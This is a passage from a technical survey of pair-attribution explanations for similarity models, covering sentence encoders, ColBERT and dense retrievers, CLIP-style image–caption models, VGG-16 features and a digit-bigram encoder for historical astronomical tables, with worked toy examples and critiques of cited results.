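For biomedical text, Vasileiou and Eberle used BIOSSES, a set of 100 sentence pairs rated by five experts, and listed the strongest token pairs among the quarter of sentence pairs with the highest scores. SBERT and BERT relied on repeated words, such as "leukemia" with "leukemia". SGPT's list included pairs with names of molecules that regulate genes, such as "miR-126" with "reports" and "miR-223" with "regulates". Vasileiou and Eberle interpret this as SGPT having a better grasp of the specialist vocabulary. The evidence for this is weak, because SGPT's list also included "regulated" with "of", and its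 correlation with the experts' ratings was 69.6 against 66.7 for SBERT. On 100 pairs, a correlation of this size has a standard error of about 5 points. A clearer result is that all three encoders scored similar sentences well and dissimilar ones badly, as one would expect if they mostly match words.

Möller and colleagues also found, with integrated Jacobians, that sentence encoders favour nouns and verbs. In a pilot study, they then examined how many token pairs a score depends on. For 1,000 test examples from the STS benchmark, they sorted the pairs by the absolute size of their shares of the score and added up the shares in that order. The top 5% of pairs summed on average to 77% of the score, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points, so in many cases the sum was far above the score or even negative. They needed at least 78% of the pairs to bring the standard deviation below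 5%, and at least 92% to bring it below 2%.

Two sentences of 12 tokens each form 144 token pairs, of which the top 5% is about 7 pairs and 78% is about 112. A drawing of the seven strongest matches can therefore leave out most of what determines the score. The parts-of-speech lists have the same weakness because they also describe the largest contributions.

Evidence from methods other than attribution also suggests that nouns are important for similarity. Opitz and colleagues report that Nikolaev and Padó built sentences with fixed structures and measured which shared elements raised the similarity. Sharing the nouns that name the participants raised it more than sharing the verb.

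### A sentence and its negation

An encoder that mostly matches nouns should have trouble with "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe". A small example shows what the different explanations make of this pair. Keep only the words "drug", "safe" and "not", and suppose that their input vectors are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −1). In the second sentence, an attention layer mixes "not" and "safe", so that each ends up with half of both:

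½ · (0, 2) + ½ · (0, −1) = (0, 0.5)

The other tokens keep their vectors, and the encoder adds up the final vectors of each sentence to get the embeddings (2, 2) and (2, 1). Their score is 6, compared with 8 for the first sentence with itself.

| Word in sentence 1 and word in sentence 2 | Products of final token vectors | BiLRP, traced to the input words |
|---|---|---|
| "drug" and "drug" | 4 | 4 |
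| "safe" and "safe" | 1 | 4 |
| "safe" and "not" | 1 | −2 |
| Sum | 6 | 6 |

Both columns add up to the score. In the final vectors, "not" appears to partly match "safe" because its vector is by then half made of "safe". BiLRP gives the pair a negative share, which agrees with the effect of deleting "not", since the score then returns to 8. FIxLIP, which masks words, would find the same three values.

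The two methods disagree when a word affects the score only by redirecting attention. Suppose that "not" has the input vector (0, 0) and keeps it, but still draws half of the attention of "safe", whose final vector becomes (0, 1). The score is 6 again. BiLRP holds the attention weights constant, so it gives the pair "safe" and "safe" a share of 2 and "not" a share of zero, although deleting "not" still raises the score to 8. FIxLIP with p = 0.5 would give −1 each to the pair of "safe" in the first sentence and "not" in the second, and to the pair of "not" and "safe" within the second sentence. Integrated Jacobians also differentiate the attention weights, so they can credit "not", but the amount depends on the reference. A blank row for a negation in a BiLRP matrix is therefore weak evidence that the encoder ignored the word.

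Trained encoders show the same difference between layers. Möller and colleagues found that the word "poorly" in one sentence lowered the score when they attributed to layers 7 and 11 of S-MPNet, but not when they attributed to the output layer. Overall, 38% of the shares at layer 11 were negative, while 95% of those at the output layer were positive.

A negative share doesn't mean that the encoder handles negation well enough. In both versions of the example, the cosine of the two sentences is 0.95, so a search for "the drug is safe" could still return the opposite claim near the top. Opitz and colleagues cite a test by Weller and colleagues (2024) in which most retrieval models did no better than random at ranking documents that differed only by a negation. Attribution can show whether a "not" lowered the score, but a ranking test like this one is needed to show whether it lowered the score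 enough.

### Late interaction

Some retrieval models avoid pooling altogether. ColBERT keeps one vector per token for the query and for each document. Every query token looks for its best match among the document's tokens, and the score is the sum of these matches:

$$y(q, d) = \sum_i \max_j\; q_i \cdot d_j$$

Researchers call this late interaction, because the model compares the two texts only after encoding each of them. Models that compare one embedding per text are called dense retrievers. The token-pair similarities that make up a ColBERT score explain it without a backward pass, and they sum exactly to the score. Opitz and colleagues recommend ColBERT to users who want to see quickly which parts of a query and a document matched.

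Late-interaction retrieval needs a lot of storage because the index holds a vector for every token of every document. Kankanampati, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *A Voronoi Cell Formulation for Principled Token Pruning in Late-Interaction Retrieval Models*, reduce it by estimating how much of the vector space has each document token as its best match. Tokens that are the best match for only a small region can be removed. The estimate also measures a token's influence.

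The sum is exact for token vectors, but a match between token vectors is not always a match between words. Opitz and colleagues warn that the context in each vector can make the alignment deceptive. In the drug example, the final vectors of "not" and "safe" in the second sentence are identical, so the query token "safe" would match either equally well. If the model scales token vectors to length one, the match is perfect and the two sentences get the highest possible score. The example exaggerates the problem because its vectors have only two entries, but in general a document token adds nothing to the score if it is not the best match for any query token. An extra "not" like this in the document can lower the score only by changing the vectors around it.

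Each match is a dot product of two encoder vectors, so BiLRP could trace it back to the input words. This would give an exact list of matches and show which words contribute to each, but it would require the backward passes that late interaction avoids.

Newer systems combine both kinds of score. *UIBK-Embedding* (2026) describes an encoder that returns one vector for the whole text and one per token. The two outputs share most of the network but use separate copies of the last four layers, so a pass takes 26 layer evaluations instead of 22. The token matches explain the token score exactly but are only indirect evidence about the single-vector score, which comes from layers with different weights.

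*Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) attributes the problem to reducing the comparison of query and document to one cosine, and not necessarily to the token vectors. It proposes finding candidates with ordinary embeddings and then checking them with a small transformer that reads the full table of cosines between query and document tokens. A person can read the same table, but the final score is no longer a sum of its cells, so the table doesn't show how much each token pair contributed, as it does in ColBERT.

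### Tests of retrievers

Researchers have also used pair matrices to form hypotheses for experiments. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, used DecompX, which splits an embedding into one vector per input token. The dot products between a query's token vectors and a document's form a pair matrix. In 60 cases where a retriever failed, the team noticed that "esteban gomez" did not match "estevao gomes", that repeating a name raised the score, that names early in a document contributed more to the score, and that the answer to the question contributed less than the name.

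They then tested each suspicion with edited documents. They used Re-DocRED, a collection of Wikipedia texts with labelled facts, to make questions such as "What is the sister city of Leonessa?". For each test, they built 250 pairs of documents that differed in only one respect. To test position, for example, they moved the sentence with the answer from the start of the document to later places.

Retrievers preferred shorter documents, answers near the beginning, repeated names and exact spellings. Every model gave a document a lower score when its answer was moved further back. Two versions of the better-trained Dragon model preferred documents containing the answer to similar ones without it, but Contriever, which was trained without labelled questions, did not. These comparisons use t-statistics, which measure how consistent a preference is, not how large it is.

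The practical effect is clearer in a test that combined the weaknesses. Retrievers chose between a document with the answer and a foil that lacked it but, for instance, repeated the name from the question three times. Even the best models chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. When Fayyaz and colleagues gave the documents the retrievers preferred to a language model that answers questions, it did 34% worse than with no documents.

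The preferences for exact spellings and repeated names fit the attribution studies, where encoders often matched identical tokens and relied on nouns. The preference for short documents is harder to see in a pair matrix. With mean pooling and a dot product, adding 20 unrelated tokens to a 20-token document halves every token pair's contribution to the score, if the new tokens contribute nothing and leave the other vectors unchanged. Each matrix looks reasonable by itself, so a user sees the preference only by comparing two. This mechanism could apply to the two Contriever models, which average their token vectors. The other four models use the start marker's vector instead, so their preference for short documents must have another cause.

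Researchers have mostly applied token-pair attributions to encoders of BERT's generation. *Xetrieval* (2026) reviews explanations for dense retrieval and lists only the work of Möller's team and of Vasileiou and Eberle under interaction attributions. Its own method breaks embeddings into sparse features that people can describe in words. These features can represent a shared topic that no single pair of words expresses, but someone has to check that the descriptions fit the features.

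*IMRNNs* (2026) instead adds a small adapter that adjusts query and document embeddings for each search, and maps these adjustments back to keywords. The paper contrasts this with post hoc explanations, because the keywords correspond to the operations that changed the ranking. However, the keywords explain only the adjustments, so the similarity computed by the underlying encoder still needs a separate explanation.

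## Image regions and caption words in CLIP-style models

In CLIP, any systematic link between caption words and image regions must come from training. A patch enters the model as pixel values and a word as an entry in a vocabulary, and the two encoders share no parameters, so an untrained model has no built-in tendency to link the word "dog" to a picture of a dog rather than to a picture of a chair. By contrast, two sentences can score highly because they repeat a word, and even an untrained image encoder can link a patch to its copy in a second photograph.

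For a dual encoder, the pair matrix has image patches as rows and caption tokens as columns. With a 14 × 14 grid and ten tokens, it has 1,960 shares. A user can select a word and see its shares as a heatmap over the image, or select a region and see its shares over the caption. Moeller and colleagues draw both views from the same matrix. CLIP's training compares whole images with whole captions, with no labels matching words to regions.

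In CLIP, links between image regions and caption words can't simply come from multiplying the final patch vectors by the final token vectors, as links between words could in ColBERT, because the score doesn't use the final patch vectors. The image embedding comes from the class token, an extra token that collects information from the patches, and the text embedding comes from the end marker. In the pointing game on COCO, the top patch fell inside the correct box in only 21.4% of cases when patches were scored by products of output vectors, compared with 79.0% for integrated Jacobians.

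### Heatmaps for a chosen caption

Most explanation methods for CLIP produce heatmaps. Grad-ECLIP, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, starts from the last attention layer of the image encoder, where the class token computes a weighted sum o of one vector v_i per patch. The heat on patch i is

$$H_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c\, \lambda_i\, v_{ic}\Big), \qquad w_c = \frac{\partial S}{\partial o_c}$$

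Here S is the cosine similarity between the image and caption embeddings, and c indexes the vector entries. The weights w_c depend on the caption's embedding, so each caption has its own heatmap. The factor λ_i reflects the class token's attention to patch i.

CLIP's attention weights concentrate on very few patches, so Grad-ECLIP skips the softmax and rescales the raw attention scores to run from 0 to 1. For three patches with raw scores of 4, 3 and 1, softmax gives weights of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, while rescaling gives 1, 0.67 and 0. The second patch therefore counts for more, but the heatmap values no longer add up to the similarity score. The ReLU also removes every patch that lowers the similarity score. To make a heatmap over the caption, the method applies the same steps to the end-of-text token in the last eight layers of the text encoder.

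M2IB, the multimodal information bottleneck method, searches for compressed versions of the image and text features that discard as much information as possible while preserving the match between the two inputs. The remaining information forms one heatmap for each input. Zhao and colleagues object that the search depends on several settings, which makes the method harder to apply generally.

Such heatmaps can change with the caption. For one photograph of a person in the snow, Grad-ECLIP highlighted the hands for "holding", and the legs and some background sticks for "standing", possibly because the sticks were standing in the snow too. M2IB failed on both verbs. For "banana", Grad-ECLIP highlighted the yellow areas of a photograph and a coloured drawing, but in a pencil sketch it highlighted the curve of the fruit. Zhao and colleagues infer that CLIP relies more on colour than on shape when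 both are available. Three pictures are weak evidence, and a photograph of a blue banana would test this more directly.

A heatmap for a one-word caption explains the score of that caption, which can differ from what the word contributes to a longer one. For a photograph of a hot dog, the caption "dog" refers to an animal, while the same word in "a hot dog on a table" helps to name the food. A closer substitute is to subtract the heatmap for the caption without the word from the heatmap for the full caption. With Gradient × Input on a dot product, the result is exactly the heatmap for the change in the caption's embedding. That change includes the effect of removing the word on the other words' vectors, so the result is still not quite the word's own column of the pair matrix. With Grad-ECLIP, the ReLU makes the subtraction less exact.

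### How often a word's shares fall on its object

Moeller and colleagues measured the links between words and objects on three collections with boxes around the objects: the COCO pairs from their pointing game, 8,000 pairs from Flickr30k, and 500 pairs with captions generated from templates. They kept only objects whose class appeared once in the image and whose box was larger than one patch. Besides the pointing game, they measured the energy inside the box, which is the percentage of a word's positive attribution that falls there.

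They compared OpenAI's CLIP with versions that other groups had trained on different web collections. They also fine-tuned each model for five epochs on captioned images from COCO's training set, using the ordinary contrastive objective and no bounding boxes. All the models in the table use 16 × 16 pixel patches, and the results are for COCO's validation images.

| Training data | Median energy in box, before | After | Top patch in box, before | After |
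|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's collection | 72.3% | 78.0% | 79.0% | 82.9% |
| LAION | 49.4% | 71.1% | 63.3% | 83.2% |
| CommonPool | 43.0% | 57.7% | 58.8% | 67.1% |
| DataComp | 38.5% | 72.4% | 56.0% | 75.1% |
| DFN | 46.5% | 71.4% | 54.3% | 74.6% |
| MetaCLIP | 44.2% | 57.5% | 52.3% | 77.1% |

OpenAI's model matched words to objects well even before fine-tuning, and the others improved considerably after fine-tuning on COCO captions. On Flickr30k, this fine-tuning raised the pointing game score of OpenAI's model from 72.1% to 79.0% and that of the LAION model from 52.0% to about 62%. On the template captions, the two models scored 65.0% and 51.6% without fine-tuning.

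Moeller and colleagues conclude that CLIP models generalise poorly outside their training data and need explicit exposure to some kinds of object. The gains from fine-tuning support this, because the images and boxes were the same before and after. But the explanation may also be partly technical, because the shares refer to vectors in the second-last layer, which already mix information from several patches. Fine-tuning could therefore move information about an object back to the patches that show it without making the encoder better at recognising the object.

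In the LAION model before fine-tuning, the average energy inside the box varied by class from 0.92 for sheep to 0.07 for snowboards. Bears and elephants were also near the top, and mobile phones and baseball bats near the bottom. Object size probably explains some of this gap. If a method spread its positive attribution evenly over the image, the energy inside a box would equal the box's share of the image area, and a sheep usually fills more of a photograph than a phone does. A fair comparison between classes would need this baseline for each box.

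The gains from fine-tuning were largest for horses, benches, giraffes, aeroplanes and clocks, and object size cannot explain them. In one example, the original LAION model did not link the word "clock" to the clock in the image, and in another, the attribution between the word "surfboard" and the surfboard was negative. The fine-tuned model linked both words to the correct objects.

To see what went wrong, Moeller and colleagues collected about 200 COCO pairs for each of three models in which less than 20% of the energy was inside the box. They sorted the failures into five groups:

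- scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms, offices and baseball fields
- attributions that extend slightly beyond the box
- objects that are partly hidden
- objects the model mistook for something else
- difficult or unusual scenes.

The first group made up about half of the failures in all three models. Contrastive training could plausibly cause this. If tennis rackets nearly always appear on tennis courts, both the racket and the court help match a photograph to its caption, and the loss does little to make the encoder separate them. Moeller and colleagues suggest adding training examples, possibly synthetic, that break up such combinations.

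### CLIP compared with SigLIP-2

Baniecki and colleagues also used FIxLIP and their collage version of the pointing game to compare CLIP with SigLIP, a similar model from Google, and its successor SigLIP-2. The developers of SigLIP-2 designed it partly for better localisation. The table shows the results for captions that named one object and captions that named all four. The number after the slash is the patch size in pixels.

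| Encoder size | Model | 1 object | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| ViT-B/32 | SigLIP-2 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| ViT-B/16 | SigLIP | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| ViT-B/16 | SigLIP-2 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| ViT-L/16 | SigLIP | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| ViT-L/16 | SigLIP-2 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

SigLIP-2 beat CLIP by 0.04 to 0.07 at the two sizes where Baniecki and colleagues tested both models. At the largest size, SigLIP-2 was level with the first SigLIP, so the advantage does not extend to every version.

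The two pointing games also differ in how scores change with patch size. For OpenAI's CLIP, integrated Jacobians put the top patch in the right box in 69.1% of cases with 32-pixel patches and 79.0% with 16-pixel patches. FIxLIP's scores for the same sizes were 0.83 and 0.81. A large patch can easily extend beyond the box around an object, but it fits inside one quarter of a collage.

In the collages, any patch in the right photograph counts as correct, including its background, so an encoder that links "cat" to the sofa beneath the cat scores as well as one that links the word to the animal. The collages therefore test whether an encoder can distinguish four photographs, which is a weaker requirement than linking a word to its object.

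### Reliance on the background

Whether CLIP models recognise objects by their surroundings is the subject of Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, in *Concept Regions Matter*, a preprint from November 2025. Their explanation method, CCI (Cluster-based Concept Importance), groups an image's patch embeddings into clusters, which often correspond to an object or a stretch of background. It then blocks attention to one cluster at a time in every layer of the image encoder, leaving the pixels unchanged, and records how far the similarity score falls. If Δs_k is the fall for cluster k, the weight of that cluster in the heatmap is

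$$w_k = \frac{\Delta s_k}{\sum_j \Delta s_j}$$

CCI is a first-order method because the caption stays fixed and each cluster gets a single weight. This is enough when the caption is one class name and the question is whether the object or the background supports it. It cannot show whether the grass in a photograph matches "cow" or "meadow" in a longer caption. The division can also distort the weights. If blocking one cluster lowers the score by 0.05 and blocking another raises it by 0.03, the weights are 2.5 and −1.5.

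Agarwal and colleagues used CCI to sort CLIP's image classification errors. They outlined the object and the background with a segmentation model, then measured how much the heatmap for the wrongly predicted class overlapped with each. On ImageNet, 9.1% of the errors were background-driven. Another 46.6% were confusions between similar classes, such as two species of ape, in which the heatmap focused on the object. On CounterAnimals, an existing benchmark designed to expose reliance on backgrounds, only 6.7% of errors were background-driven.

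They then built a harder benchmark, COVAR, from 50 photographs in each of 33 ImageNet classes. An image-editing model gave each photograph 20 new backgrounds. Eleven further changes to each picture, such as altering its scale, viewpoint or rotation, bring the total to 396,000 images. The new backgrounds alone lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP with 16-pixel patches by about 24 points on average. Accuracy barely changed for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others.

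The paper tests 18 encoders, and the table shows seven of them. The background columns give the percentage of each model's errors that CCI classified as background-driven.

| Encoder | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Background errors | Accuracy, object rescaled | Background errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 47.9% | 14.0% | 22.1% | 38.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 52.2% | 15.6% | 25.0% | 33.9% |
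| CLIP ViT-B/32, DataComp | 55.8% | 23.6% | 24.2% | 50.7% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, DataComp | 55.7% | 14.2% | 27.2% | 30.5% |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14, LAION | 61.6% | 17.8% | 33.5% | 32.7% |
| SigLIP-2 ViT-B/32 | 54.8% | 36.0% | 25.6% | 45.7% |
| SigLIP-2 ViT-B/16, 384-pixel images | 64.1% | 19.8% | 37.8% | 36.8% |

Changing the object's scale harmed performance most and roughly doubled the share of background errors for most models. Larger models were more accurate but still made these errors. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that curated training data such as DataComp reduces reliance on the background. Their results support this only weakly, since among models with 32-pixel patches, the DataComp model had a larger share of background errors than OpenAI's.

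SigLIP-2 with 32-pixel patches had the best scores in the collage test, but on COVAR's new backgrounds it also had the largest share of errors that were background errors. These errors occurred in about 16% of all images (that share multiplied by the error rate), compared with 7% for OpenAI's CLIP with the same patch size. The two results are compatible because the collage test gives credit for links to the background of the right photograph. A high pointing score therefore does not show that an encoder relies on the object.

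The error counts depend on CCI's accuracy. With 32-pixel patches the heatmap is coarse, so it spills over the edge of an object more easily, and when the object is small, more of any heatmap falls on the background by chance. These effects may account for part of the increase for rescaled objects. Coarseness does not explain everything, however, because on the new backgrounds OpenAI's model had slightly fewer background errors with large patches than with small ones. The counts also omit correct answers that relied on the background. In one of the paper's examples, CLIP correctly identified a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, from the water around it.

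### A caption that names an absent object

A pair matrix has shares for every caption word, including words for things not in the picture. If each word's heat map uses its own colour scale, the strongest patch for an absent object is as bright as the strongest patch for one that is present, even if its share is ten times smaller. Using one scale for all the words avoids this.

When Moeller and colleagues tested false captions, the share of the similarity score attributed to the false word and the original object's box usually fell. A share can fall and still be positive, so a drop doesn't necessarily mean that the box counted against the false word. The test also doesn't show which other parts of the image supported that word.

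The support for a caption word can come from an object's surroundings. Agarwal and colleagues show a photograph that CLIP wrongly labelled "croquet ball", in which CCI's heatmap highlights the grass. For a longer caption, a pair explanation could show that the grass contributed through "croquet ball" and not through the other words. Grad-ECLIP could also highlight the grass, but its ReLU would hide any region that counted against the caption.

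### Two objects with swapped attributes

Given a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, a good encoder should prefer the caption "a red cube and a blue sphere" to "a blue cube and a red sphere". Baniecki and colleagues cite work by Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) on why vision–language models behave like bags of words, which suggests this case is difficult for CLIP.

Two simple encoders show what a pair matrix would reveal. The first, a bag of words, has one embedding entry each for red, blue, cube and sphere, and sums each entry over all regions or words. The second has one entry for each combination of colour and shape, so "red" and "cube" raise the entry for "red cube" only when they describe the same object. The shares below are computed with integrated Jacobians, using blank references whose embeddings are zero.

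| Word and region | Bag of words, true caption | Bag of words, swapped caption | Combinations, true caption | Combinations, swapped caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" and the red cube | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "cube" and the red cube | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "blue" and the blue sphere | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "sphere" and the blue sphere | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Score | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

All other word-region pairs have a share of zero. The two encoders' drawings have the same pattern for the true caption, so a user who sees only these cannot tell whether an encoder represents which colour belongs to which shape. The drawings differ for the swapped caption. The bag of words still links "red" to the red cube, although "red" now describes the sphere, and each link looks correct by itself.

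Pairs are not enough here because the match depends on the word "red", the word "cube" and the region together. The false captions in the Moeller study named a different object, so they do not test this kind of error. The simplest check is to compare the scores of the two captions. Comparing their pair matrices can then show which words' attributions failed to change after the swap.

### A caption that is also printed in the picture

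Baniecki and colleagues found a link between the caption token "doll" and an image patch containing the printed word "dollar", which suggests that CLIP can match a word to similar lettering. Because the link is between a token and pixels, the image encoder must have learned from its training data how the letters relate to the word.

If a picture contains both an object and its printed name, either may be enough for the match. Suppose a photograph shows an apple with a label that says "apple", and the score is 1 if the caption word "apple" is visible along with the fruit, the label or both, and 0 otherwise. This is the same game as in the example of the dog's head and body, so FIxLIP would show the duplication as a negative interaction between the fruit and the label, while integrated Jacobians would not show it.

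Covering the label would leave the score at 1, so a strong link to the lettering doesn't prove that the match depends on it. Covering the lettering and the object in turn would settle this. If the score stays the same with only the lettering visible, the encoder would also match the caption to a photograph of a sign with the same lettering.

### What a negative share means

For COCO images containing two different objects, each appearing once, Moeller and colleagues compared the shares between each object's name and both bounding boxes. The share between a name and its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases, while the share between a name and the other object was negative in 65.6% of cases, or 70.1% after fine-tuning. They conclude that CLIP models can lower the similarity score for mismatches as well as raise it for matches. Positive shares between a name and the other object were still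 common in scenes whose objects often appear together, such as kitchens and tennis courts.

The reference input partly determines whether a share is negative. Suppose an image embedding is the sum of its patch vectors, and a photograph has a cat patch (1, 0) and a ball patch (0, 1). The words "cat" and "ball" have the same vectors as their matching patches, and the text reference is zero. The share of a patch and a word is then the dot product of the word's vector with the patch's vector minus that of a blank patch.

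| Vector of a blank patch | Cat patch and "cat" | Cat patch and "ball" |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| (−0.3, −0.3) | 1.3 | 0.3 |

The mismatch can appear to lower the same encoder's score, leave it unchanged or raise it, depending on how the encoder represents a blank patch. In the second and third rows, the sum of the matrix differs from the true score of 2, which is a warning sign. The gap between the two columns is always 1, so the finding that names have larger shares with their own objects than with others is more reliable than the finding that mismatches have negative shares.

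A negative share also doesn't mean that removing the region will raise the score. In the second row, the ball patch has a share of 0.7 with "ball" and −0.3 with "cat". Replacing it with a blank patch lowers the score by 0.4, from 2 to 1.6.

The meaning of a negative value also depends on the method. In FIxLIP, a negative value between two image regions can mean that they provide redundant evidence for the same match, as with the fruit and the label. Grad-ECLIP has no negative values, so a region that lowers the score looks the same as one that has no effect.

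## Pair explanations of a supervised image network and of historical tables

VGG-16 was the first large network that researchers examined with BiLRP. Unlike CLIP, which was trained to compare inputs, it was trained only to classify photographs. Eberle and colleagues turned it into a similarity model by removing the classifier and taking the dot product of the activations that two images produce at a chosen layer. Because the training never specified which photographs are similar, a high score could depend on any feature that helps with classification.

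### Six pairs of photographs

The first model used layer 31, the last layer before the classifier. The photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2007, the dataset whose source tags had misled the Fisher-vector classifier.

| Photographs | What the strongest matches connect |
|---|---|
| The same animal photograph twice | Eyes, nose and ears |
| Two different birds | Eyes |
| Two aeroplanes | Front parts |
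| A horse and a sheep | The horse's muzzle and the sheep's head |
| Two scenes, each with a large animal | A small white calf at the right of the first photograph, not the large animals |
| Two cluttered scenes with cats | No clear pattern, with many negative shares and no match between the cats |

Eberle and colleagues present the horse and the calf as cases a user would not expect. The horse's muzzle is arguably a reasonable match, since it links one animal's head with another's. The calf is the more useful finding, because a person looking at the two photographs would attribute the similarity to the large animals. However, the only evidence for the calf's role is the BiLRP drawing. Covering the calf and recomputing the score would have tested it. The six pairs were also selected, so we can't tell from them how often such surprises occur.

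The drawing procedure affects what a reader sees. It rescales the pooled shares, removes those below a lower limit, caps those above an upper limit and raises the rest to a power p. The result sets the opacity of each line. With the settings for these photographs (limits of 0.25 and 13, and p = 2), a share of half the upper limit gets an opacity of 0.24, compared with 0.49 if p were 1. Eberle and colleagues point out that a large p can hide contributions that are spread over many features.

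### Which layer to reuse

Engineers often reuse a trained network for a new task and must choose which layer to take features from. Eberle and colleagues compared five layers of VGG-16 on three identification tasks. Two used photographs of faces from the Unconstrained Facial Images (UFI) and Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) datasets. The third used illustrations from the Sphaera corpus, a collection of 358 scanned astronomy textbooks from the 15th to the 17th century.

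For each task, they took one test image and the training image most similar to it, and explained the match with BiLRP. At layer 31, the explanations covered little: the eyes or the nose of a face, and a few lines of an illustration. At layer 17, they covered much more. Eberle and colleagues suspected that the top layer had discarded features that the new tasks needed, so they trained a linear classifier on the activations of each layer. The table gives its accuracy on test images:

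| Task | Classes | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 17 | Layer 24 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFI faces | 605 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| LFW faces | 61 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Sphaera illustrations | 111 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Layer 17 was more accurate than layer 31 on all three tasks, as the explanations had suggested, but they were a poor guide to the size of the difference. The explanations narrowed from layer 17 to layer 31 on every task, while accuracy fell by 43 points on UFI, 17 on LFW and only 2 on the illustrations. Broad coverage alone can't explain the accuracy, because layer 5 did worse than layer 17 even though it is closer to the pixels and retains more detail.

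Eberle and colleagues attribute the loss of fine detail to the top layers' specialisation on the original task, but small image size alone could also explain it. Layer 31 reduces each side of an image by a factor of 32, so a face of 64 × 64 pixels leaves a grid of only 2 × 2 positions, compared with 8 × 8 at layer 17. Repeating the test with larger images would help to separate the two causes.

BiLRP's settings may also explain part of the difference between the drawings. Eberle and colleagues used their lowest γ values in the layers above 17, and low values tend to give more specific results. Only explanations that start above layer 17 pass through those layers. The classifiers don't depend on γ, so their accuracies are stronger evidence than the drawings.

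### A score for invariance

An encoder is invariant to a change, such as a movement or a rotation, if the change barely affects its embedding. Invariance is useful only if the encoder still distinguishes different inputs, since an encoder that gives every image the same embedding is perfectly invariant and worthless. Eberle and colleagues therefore measure invariance as a ratio of two average similarity scores:

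$$\text{Inv} = \frac{\langle y(x, x') \rangle_{\text{local}}}{\langle y(x, x') \rangle_{\text{global}}}$$

The numerator averages over pairs of inputs that differ only by a change the encoder should ignore, and the denominator averages over all pairs. An encoder that returns the same embedding for every input has a ratio of 1.

The test used sports videos from the UCF Sports Action collection. The local pairs were frames at most five apart in the same video, since an athlete moves, turns or changes size between them. The ratio rose only slightly in the lower half of the network, from 2.30 at layer 5 to 2.43 at layer 17, then more steeply to 2.87 at layer 24 and 4.00 at layer 31.

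At face value, the top layer is the most robust to movement. Eberle and colleagues then identified the local pairs that contributed to the score at layer 31 and applied BiLRP to some of them. For a diver rotating as she left the platform, the matches linked the parts of her body. For a footballer taking a corner kick, some of the similarity came from the moving player, but a sizable amount came from the motionless corner flag behind him. For a golfer, part of the similarity came from a small red object in the grass.

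The measure rewards such matches because neighbouring frames share their background. Suppose two videos each show a moving athlete and one motionless object, a flag in the first and a red ball in the second. An encoder has one entry for the flag and one for the ball, and ignores athletes. Two frames from the same video score 1, and two frames from different videos score 0. The local average is 1, the global average is 0.5, and the ratio is 2. With ten such videos, each with its own object, the ratio would be 10, although the encoder does not represent movement.

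Eberle and colleagues call this a Clever Hans effect, because an observer who looks only at the score overestimates what the network can do. The measure is at least as much at fault as VGG-16, since recognising a flag in two frames is not a mistake. They give no figure for the flag's contribution, although it could be calculated by adding up the flag's shares in the pair matrix. They propose a measure based on explanations, possibly combined with optical flow, which estimates how each part of a picture moves from one frame to the next. Such a measure could leave out matches that don't follow the movement.

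The same thing happened with illustrations from the Sphaera corpus. The model gave high similarity scores to two pairs of illustrations that differed only by a rotation. BiLRP attributed the scores mainly to fixed elements, at the centre of the image in one pair and at its border in the other, rather than to the rotated patterns.

### Comparing astronomical tables

The Sphaera textbooks also contain tables of numbers, such as the positions of the Sun over the year. Historians want to know which tables recur in which books, because this shows how mathematical knowledge spread. Deciding whether two tables are the same takes expertise. *Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities* gives the example of two tables of the Sun's distance from the celestial equator. Oronce Finé's, from 1532, fills one page, and Christophorus Clavius's, from 1591, fills nine because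 it lists values at much smaller steps. For the same point in the sky, Finé's table gives 0° 23′ 22″ and Clavius's gives 0° 24′, which is not Finé's value rounded. Both tables still express the same relation. The corpus has about 10,000 table pages, so there are roughly 50 million pairs to compare.

Because labelled examples of similar tables were so scarce, Eberle and colleagues built an encoder that needed none. This "bigram network" counts bigrams, which are pairs of neighbouring digits from 00 to 99, in three steps:

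1. A small convolutional network turns the scanned page into ten maps, one for each digit, with a bright spot wherever that digit occurs. It learned from a few hundred labelled digits and a similar number of patches from pages without tables.
2. For each bigram, a fixed rule shifts the second digit's map sideways, by 8, 10 or 12 pixels for instance, and takes the smaller of the two values at each position. The result is high only where both digits are present side by side. The rule keeps the best of the shifts.
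3. Adding up each bigram's map over the page gives an embedding with 100 entries.

With a_j and a_k as the maps for digits j and k, and τ as the shift, the last two steps are

$$a_{jk} = \max_{\tau} \min\{a_j, \tau(a_k)\}, \qquad \varphi_{jk} = \sum_{\text{positions}} a_{jk}$$

If each detected bigram counts as 1, a page with the numbers 12, 25 and 12 has an entry of 2 for "12" and 1 for "25". A page with 25 and 12 has 1 for each. The two pages' score is 2×1 + 1×1 = 3, regardless of where the numbers appear on the page. The network can also count bigrams that never appeared in training, because it only had to learn single digits.

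Eberle and colleagues then used BiLRP to explain the similarity of two tables, which a person had already found to be similar, under the bigram network and under layer 17 of VGG-16. The bigram network matched the right pairs of digits, including those in sequences at different positions on the two pages. VGG-16 did not distinguish between different pairs of digits, and part of its score came from the borders of the tables.

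### Whether one pair of tables is enough

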